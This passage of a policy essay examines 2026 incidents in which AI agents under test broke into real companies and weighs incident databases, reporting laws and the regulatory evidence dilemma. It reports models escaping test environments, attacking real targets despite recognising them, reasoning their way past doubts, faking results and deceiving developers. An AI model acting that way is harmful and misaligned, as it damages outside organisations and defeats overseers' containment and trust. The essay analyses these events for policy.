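Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they initially took real companies for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are not enough to establish one.

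In May, Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during tests that were also run by Irregular. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google says the incidents did no damage and does not regard them as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

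| Developer | Time of the incidents (2026) | How the developer learned of them | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Alert about its own systems, 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April onwards | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September |

A company may revise its first explanation of an incident. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, it blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Google's models stopped sooner than Claude Opus 4.7 did, so Google's explanation may hold up better, but Google has published much less information for outsiders to judge it by.

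The incidents at Irregular also show how one mistake can affect several developers. Irregular told Sabin that the faults behind the Gemini incidents had led to similar incidents with other companies' models. An insurer that covered several of these developers could have faced correlated losses, with claims from all of them at once.

### The case for separate rules

People outside a company have little protection against its unreleased models. When OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, users complained and the company withdrew it within days. An internal model has no public users to complain, and its victims may not know they have been attacked. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed.

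Testers often switch off safeguards on purpose, so the test environment has to contain whatever the model does. Anthropic says that developers test models because they don't yet know what the models can do, and that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as its other systems. Its security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

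Both companies have since tightened their procedures. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to:

- run tests without internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions;
- monitor runs as they happen, and end any that go outside those limits.

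OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Before this change, the run on 27 June continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it.

These are sensible measures, but they are voluntary. A company under pressure from competitors could relax them, and other developers need not adopt them at all. This is the main reason to have binding rules. METR also wants outsiders involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. (Whether companies should have to report such incidents is a separate question.)

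Rules that covered only testing and internal use would still start too late, because OpenAI's agents first tried to reach the internet during training. A rule could instead apply whenever a company runs a sufficiently large model with access to tools, whatever the purpose. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a size threshold that covered one would probably have covered the other. However, such a threshold could miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous.

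### Would rules discourage testing?

The main objection to such rules is that they would discourage the tests that reveal danger. Developers learn what a model can do by running it without its usual safeguards. SecureBio, for example, found a weakness in one model's refusals only because OpenAI had given it a version with the outer filters switched off. If such tests brought legal duties and the risk of penalties, a company might run fewer of them or run weaker ones.

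A company might also stop looking for past incidents if each one it found led to a fine. Nobody forced Anthropic to review 141,006 runs, and the two victims it first reached hadn't noticed anything. METR's investigators had a similar concern that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

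Strict security also takes time. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models while it improved its controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Large companies can absorb such delays, but a small independent tester with three weeks to examine a model may not be able to build a hardened environment in time.

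The objection is much more convincing against punishing companies for incidents they find and disclose than against requiring them to contain their models. Anthropic had resumed its outside tests under the new conditions by the end of August, so better containment delayed the tests but didn't end them. Anthropic is only one company, though, and it chose the conditions itself. A legal standard might be slower to correct if it turned out to be wrong. But if the standard applied to running a powerful model for any purpose, a company could not avoid it by testing less.

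Internet access is a harder case because cutting it off can make a test less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access in a cybersecurity exercise that began on 25 July so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the institute had since identified 19 events in which models went outside the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had not told the models what they were allowed to do online, and it considers this a possible cause.

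Clearer instructions might prevent many such incidents without disconnecting the model, as they did in the institute's later exercises with GPT-6 Astra. But instructions work only if the model follows them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they were outside their task. Banning internet access in every test would be safer for outsiders, but testers would learn less about what a model can do when connected, as it often will be after release.

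## How evidence from incidents builds up, and why it lags

When tests miss a failure, the remaining evidence comes from incidents, which are events where an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents and announced it within days. But many people harmed by an AI system never learn that one was involved, and what happened to them can take years to become usable evidence.

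### From a wrong answer to usable evidence

Suppose that in January a man asks a chatbot about a mole that has changed shape, and the chatbot wrongly tells him it is harmless. He doesn't see a doctor. In October he learns that he has melanoma, a skin cancer that is much easier to cure when doctors find it early.

A regulator can learn from this case only if somebody notices that the chatbot played a part. Patients often come in late, so the doctor has no particular reason to ask about chatbots. The man may have forgotten the conversation. The company has a record of it but doesn't know the mole was cancerous, and the doctor, who does know, can't see the record. Auditors of AI systems often have this problem. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct answers auditors need to check a system's output may arrive late or never.

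If the man does remember, somebody still has to trace the advice to a particular model. By October the man may have deleted the chat. The company may also have replaced the model several times, so an outside researcher who asks the current chatbot the same question may be testing a different model.

The company may then keep the case private because of a lawsuit, the patient's privacy or its own reputation. Disclosure can be slow even when no medical records are involved. Gemini's break-ins in May became public only in September. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes another incident from May, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Reuters made it public only months later. Companies also differ in how much they reveal about their procedures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, published OpenAI's description of its incident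 response plans but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

One case of melanoma diagnosed late could also be a coincidence. Somebody has to collect similar cases, which is difficult if patients, doctors and companies send their reports to different places or send none. Finally, investigators have to work out the cause. Perhaps the man would have put off seeing a doctor anyway, or perhaps he described the mole so badly that a dermatologist would have made the same mistake. To find out, they need the original conversation and ideally the original model, if the company still runs it.

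### How long it takes to collect enough cases

A simple formula shows how much these obstacles matter. Let p be the share of conversations that cause a certain failure, N the number of conversations a day, and r the chance that a case is recognised, meaning that somebody notices it, traces it to the model and makes it known. There are then p × N × r recognised cases a day on average, and the expected time to collect k of them is:

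T = k / (p × N × r)

This assumes that the three quantities stay constant. If the harm takes time to appear, that delay adds to the wait. The actual wait can also be much longer than the average. When k is 1, there is a 5% chance that it will be at least three times the average, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

The table compares the missed melanoma with a chatbot that flatters its users. All the figures are invented.

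| | Flattery | Missed melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Conversations a day (N) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chance of recognition (r) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Recognised cases a day | 10 | 0.002 |
| Cases needed (k) | 20 | 5 |
| Expected time to collect them | 2 days | 2,500 days |
| Delay before the harm appears | None | 9 months |
| Total | 2 days | About 7.6 years |

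A one in 50 chance of recognition may be optimistic for melanoma. It would require, for example, that one patient in five tells a doctor about the chatbot, that somebody can trace one in five of those cases to a model, and that half of the traced cases become public.

In 2026 a model rarely stays a company's newest for long. OpenAI released a new version about every two months, going from GPT-5.4 in March to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in between. At that pace, the evidence of flattery arrives while the model is still new, but the evidence about melanoma comes more than 40 versions later. In two months, the model would give false reassurance to about six people whose cancer then got worse, and there is an 89% chance that nobody would ever recognise any of those cases.

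The models also change a lot in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and newer agents can handle much longer tasks. Incidents involving an agent that can work for ten minutes are a poor guide to what may go wrong when an agent works for a whole day.

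Old evidence still has some value, because people often keep using a model after its successor comes out, and successors can inherit its faults, as GPT-5.4 did with calculator hacking. If the failure rate stays roughly the same from one version to the next, researchers can combine cases from all of them instead of starting again with each release. But they need evidence to know whether the rate has stayed the same.

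A larger service produces evidence sooner. With a billion conversations a day instead of 10 million, the five melanoma cases would take 25 days to collect, and most of the wait would be the nine months before the cancer is found. But the expected number of people harmed by the time of the fifth recognised case is k/r, or 250, however large the service is. The only way to reach five recognised cases with fewer people harmed is to recognise a larger share of cases. If r rose from one in 50 to one in five, the number harmed would fall from 250 to 25. This is probably the best argument for making companies report incidents, provided the companies know about them.

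### Failures that produce evidence quickly

Evidence about visible failures can arrive quickly. GPT-4o's flattery was clear to OpenAI within days. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. The city suspended the service, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, had an entry for the crash within about a week. The damage was immediate, and it was clear that an AI system was involved.

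Companies can also find some failures in their own records without waiting for complaints. OpenAI counted calculator hacking in real ChatGPT conversations, although few users would have noticed it. In such cases the evidence exists early, and most of the delay for regulators comes from waiting for companies to disclose it.

Early reports of an incident may leave out what a regulator most needs to know. In late October, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during tests run by the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch's account appeared about three weeks later and named no model or developer, because Epoch had not verified which ones were involved. The cause of the Toyooka crash was still unknown when the city announced the crash. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that neither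 company had given the attack's exact date. OpenAI's technical report followed about a month later.

The claim that evidence lags is strongest for harms that are rare, slow to appear or hard to connect to a model. It is mostly wrong about how long it takes to learn that a common, obvious fault exists.

### Two collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database records harms and near-harms from the use of AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group the reports about one event under a single incident number. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, is incident 1604, which had 12 reports at one point. By mid-November 2026, the numbers had reached 1828, which is roughly how many incidents the database held.

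The database is growing faster. It added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July 2026. But Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, warns against using such figures to measure how often harm occurs. In his roundup for May to July 2026, he explains that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led him to search the local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

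Incidents can be added to the list years after they happen. In the same roundup, 47 of the first 122 incidents have dates before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Some of these delays arise because Atherton deliberately searched for old cases, so they don't show how long a typical incident takes to become known. But late additions mean that a count for any recent year is incomplete. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes a warning that the figures for past years keep changing.

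The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a more automated method. Software for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* searches news articles from around the world, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to label each event. An "incident" has caused harm, while a "hazard" could plausibly do so. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, nearly ten times the number in the AI Incident Database.

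Much of that difference comes from what the monitor includes. Of 17 entries at the top of the list in mid-September, eight were hazards. One was a speech by the UN human rights chief and another was a scientific paper comparing language models to a virus. Two entries dated 12 September covered the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. The total also varies. Another OECD listing, whose newest entry was two days later, gave about 17,048, or 581 fewer. Perhaps the software had merged duplicates or relabelled some events.

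The OECD's method finds stories from many countries within a day or two, including ones that no volunteer would submit. The AI Incident Database has fewer entries, but a person has checked each one. Neither is likely to include the man with melanoma, because no journalist would have heard of him.

### Why a count is not a rate

To turn a count of failures into a rate, researchers need to know how much the system was used, which is called the exposure. Suppose chatbot A has 50 known incidents in 10 billion conversations and chatbot B has 10 in 500 million. Chatbot A has five times as many incidents, but chatbot B has four times as many per conversation. Public databases contain only the incident counts. AI companies generally know how many conversations they handle, but seldom publish the figure in a form that anyone could match to incidents.

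Trends in incident counts are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Chatbot use also grew enormously over that period, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use chatbots every week. Incidents per user may well have fallen. They could also have risen without the counts showing it, because journalists may have stopped covering failures that would have made the news in 2022.

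The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. But this share compares incidents with news coverage rather than with how much AI is used, so more articles about AI company profits would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

News coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. A fake video of a president is made for the public and is easy to write about. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 52 involve either scams and impersonation or political influence. Bad advice in a private conversation is much harder for a journalist to find. Research based on the database has the same biases. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents, which helps to sort them but doesn't fill in missing incidents.

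Mandatory reporting only partly solves this. American rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Lin and colleagues point out that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several can describe the same crash, and that some companies have better access to crash information than others. A company whose cars automatically transmit data after every bump may look worse than one that hears about crashes only from its customers. The reports also don't include mileage, which is why Waymo's published mileage is so valuable. Definitions can change too. California has replaced its old rules on reporting problems in tests of self-driving cars, so a difference between figures from before and after the change could reflect the new rules rather than a real trend.

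A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible, and several similar ones can help testers decide where to look. But incident counts can't show which of two models is safer, or whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

### Who has to report what

Laws that require companies to report incidents could raise the share of cases that become known. The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed such laws for the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws.

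The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
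|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
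| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice |
| What the public gets | No routine publication of reports | A yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 | An anonymised summary, from January 2028 |
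| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU's Code, companies have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be short, but the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.

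The American definition is much narrower. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage;
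- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone gets hurt or a catastrophe occurs, and the deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring it out.

California also asks for very little information. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. Developers may add information later. The law encourages but doesn't require them to report incidents with models below the computing threshold. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs the portal for these reports and also accepts reports from the public. Large developers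 must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York has more room to improve its rules. Its new office can require more information after an incident, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The July attack and the reporting laws

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these laws, and California's did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta were not covered either.

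In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and doubted that the attack qualified. Because no one died or was injured, it could qualify only as deception. OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company during a test that was not designed to bring out deception. But it was hard to argue that an attack with limited financial damage had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

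Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company must settle difficult questions about deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency.

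A broad reporting duty also has drawbacks. Companies might send in hundreds of trivial cases to be safe, and a small state office could miss the important one. It is also hard to define which incidents must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Even so, a definition that leaves out an attack in which hundreds of agents broke into another company is too narrow for California to learn much about AI risks before a disaster. OpenAI seems to agree that the law needs work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

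The reporting deadlines matter less than which incidents the rules cover and how much detail they require. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the attack, the company would have had to report it by about 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, before any of these dates. But outsiders still lacked an explanation of how the agents got out and what warnings the company had missed, and a short statement to California would not have provided one.

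The EU's rules are a better fit because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and calls for a follow-up on causes. They might have applied at least to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. But no report to the AI Office about the attack appears to be public.

The same is true of every other mandatory report from 2026. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't tell whether no incidents occurred or whether incidents went unreported. If the first summary anonymises and combines only two or three incidents, it may not reveal much about any of them.

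Nearly everything the public knows about the attack comes from what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose, and from the investigators OpenAI let in. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's SB 53 by the research organisation Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It also concludes that California will have to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the law has produced little evidence that the public can use.

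### What aviation does differently

An expert report commissioned by California suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to those for aviation and medicines, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Aviation is a useful comparison because its reporting system covers many events that hurt nobody.

In the United States, airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, of accidents and certain other events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The board can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, and it publishes its findings. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report close calls confidentially to NASA, which has collected these reports since 1976. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally doesn't punish a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within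 ten days. The authorities also collect flight hours and departures, so they can calculate accident rates.

Counting close calls increases p in the formula, because they are far more common than crashes. Protecting people who report raises r. Both shorten the wait for evidence without requiring more deaths. By contrast, California's law leaves out most events that haven't yet hurt anyone.

Even this system can be too slow. With the Boeing 737 MAX, evidence arrived fairly quickly, but the authorities waited too long to act on it. On 29 October 2018, a new 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within a month, investigators had published a preliminary report describing a faulty sensor and an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept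 flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

The final report on the first 737 MAX crash took a year. It was still useful, because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades and the plane later returned to service with changes. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, a company would release five or six new models in a year. Investigators of AI incidents therefore need to publish their main findings within weeks. METR's investigators published theirs about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. But they could investigate only because OpenAI invited them, whereas an airline can't keep the Safety Board out after a crash.

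## The evidence dilemma as an argument

Better reporting and quicker investigations would shorten the wait for evidence, but a regulator worried about a rare or slow harm would still have to decide before much of it arrived. Set out in steps, the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems gain new capabilities quickly.
2. Evidence of the harm they do comes late.
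3. A rule made before the evidence arrives may be wrong and hard to undo.
4. A rule made after the evidence arrives may follow harm that nobody can undo.
5. So a government takes a serious risk whenever it acts.

Whether a government should act now or wait depends on whether acting too early or too late is the greater risk, and the evidence dilemma doesn't settle that. Anyone who cites the dilemma as a reason to hold off, or to legislate at once, is relying on a further claim about which risk is greater.

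### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The argument is older than today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

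*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

In Collingridge's version of the dilemma, the technology becomes entrenched. Bengio and colleagues worry more that a bad rule will become entrenched, and that people will come to harm while a government waits. The timescale also differs. Cars and nuclear power stations change over decades, so late evidence about them still describes machines in use, whereas late evidence about an AI model may describe one that its developer has already replaced.

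Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they fix it. He advised keeping several technical options open, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI has some of these features, since developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. But a single AI product can be very corrigible. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A model is much harder to correct once people have downloaded its weights.

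Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. A developer can't spend all its money on detecting and fixing errors, and to decide how much to spend, it needs some idea of how common and severe the errors will be. Collingridge denied that anyone could predict this early on. Croy thinks people are rarely completely ignorant, and that predictions improve gradually with experience. If he is right, even a rough estimate of the risk should help a government choose.

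### A small model of the choice

Suppose a government can adopt a rule now at a cost of c. The rule would prevent a harm of size H, which will otherwise occur with probability p. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real. But if it is, a fraction f of the harm will occur before the government pays c to prevent the rest.

Acting now costs c whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger and fH + c if there is, so its average cost is p(fH + c). Waiting is therefore better only if p(fH + c) is less than c, which means

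p < c/(fH + c)

Suppose the rule costs 1 and the harm costs 100. If a tenth of the harm happens before we learn whether the risk is real, the threshold for acting now is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If half of it does, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5% should wait in the first case and act in the second, even though the harm is equally likely and equally bad in both.

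The damage the rule itself would do matters just as much. If it would delay useful medicines, and its damage is therefore 20 instead of 1, the threshold with f = 0.1 rises from 9% to 67%. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about regulation, because one expects the rule to do far more damage.

The threshold also changes if the government can reverse the rule. Suppose it repeals the rule after learning that there was no danger, but can't recover a share r of the cost. A needless rule then costs rc instead of c, and the threshold becomes rc/(fH + rc). If repeal recovers 80% of the cost, r is 0.2 and the threshold falls from 9% to 2%. If the rule becomes so entrenched that a mistake costs five times the original estimate, r is 5 and the threshold rises to 33%.

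The government may also learn nothing by waiting. In the melanoma example, patients were harmed and nobody connected their cases to a chatbot. If the government learns nothing, it faces the same choice later, after some of the harm has happened, so it should either act now or not at all. Acting is better if p is above c/H, or 1%.

| Situation | Act now if p is above (f = 0.1) | Act now if p is above (f = 0.5) |
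|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 9% | 2% |
| Repeal recovers 80% of the cost | 2% | 0.4% |
| A mistaken rule costs five times as much | 33% | 9% |
| Waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the truth | 5% | 1.3% |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 1% | 1% |

Repeal is harder in practice than in the formula, which assumes that people will learn the truth about the risk whether or not the rule is in force. If a rule stops companies from releasing a certain kind of model, nobody finds out what the model would have done, so the absence of harm doesn't show whether the rule worked or was never needed.

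### Buying the evidence

A government may be able to pay for evidence instead of waiting for it. Suppose a study costs e and shows whether the danger is real before any harm happens. The government pays e for the study, and then c for the rule only if the danger is real, so the average cost is e + pc. With p at 5% and f at 0.1, acting now costs 1, waiting costs 0.55 on average, and doing the study first costs e + 0.05 on average. The government should be willing to pay up to 0.5 for the study, half the cost of the rule.

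If p is anywhere between 1% and 90%, a study that costs a tenth as much as the rule would be better than either acting or waiting. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree to pay for the study.

Real studies miss some dangers. If a study misses half of them, and the government waits whenever the result is clean, the study is worth at most 0.25 at p = 5%, compared with 0.5 for a study that misses none. For harms that build up over months of use, there may be no study that can detect them in time.

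### The veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced a choice of this kind in September 2024, when the legislature sent him SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

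In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but insisted that any California rule rest on empirical evidence and science. Most of his specific objections were about the bill's design. It selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, so it could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

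These objections are that the rule was poorly targeted, and they would have applied even if the evidence of danger had been much stronger. Newsom's concern about small models was a prediction, and his message gave no evidence for it. He seems to have been willing to reason about dangers that had not yet appeared, at least when deciding what a good law should cover.

The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replies that the bill's safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. If so, much of the bill would have given the state evidence at a fairly low cost. The parts on liability and switching models off went further.

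Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bill, called its veto a setback for oversight of large corporations. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, the state convened experts after the veto, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help develop workable safeguards. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), concluded that governments must often make policy under uncertainty. Drawing on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy, it stressed transparency, outside audits and acting while there is political support. California's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 15 months after the veto.

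No AI catastrophe occurred in those 15 months, but this is weak evidence about whether the veto was right, because a government that took a 5% risk of catastrophe would still avoid one 19 times out of 20.

### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

The veto was part of a wider argument about "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued that governments should pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

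Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what goes into food. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them document and report their work, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because those duties produce the missing knowledge.

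They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, and many of them have worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

A clean record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

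Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with older calls in the debates over tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations without naming the speakers and invite the reader to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

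The similarity between the quotations doesn't make the claim about AI false. By 1965 the evidence against smoking was strong, while the evidence on most catastrophic AI risks is still thin. The tobacco example is more useful as a reason to ask whether people who want more evidence would also support measures to collect it.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully or partly adopted 14 of them as of February 2025, while the United States had only one, a government institute for AI safety.

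Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering models practically negligible, because the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is probably right for registration, but less clear for written risk assessments, which opponents can use in court. They quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, and conclude that the law should require documentation because companies will otherwise avoid it. But such a requirement could also discourage testing.

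Another objection is that reporting duties could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer, although one alarming report can also persuade lawmakers to overreact.

In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of researchers explained in more detail how governments could get evidence sooner. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They would also protect independent researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since companies' terms of service often forbid this. They recommend deciding in advance which findings should lead to which responses, so that people who disagree about when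 evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

This is close to what Casper and colleagues want, so the two groups mostly agree on process rules. They differ more over how much evidence a government needs before it adopts a costly restriction. In the model, it makes sense to require that a harm be more than 50% likely only if the rule costs more than the harm that would happen during the wait (c greater than fH). A rule against chatbots that misquote delivery dates may meet that condition, but a cheap safeguard against a pandemic is unlikely to. A single standard of evidence for all AI risks will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

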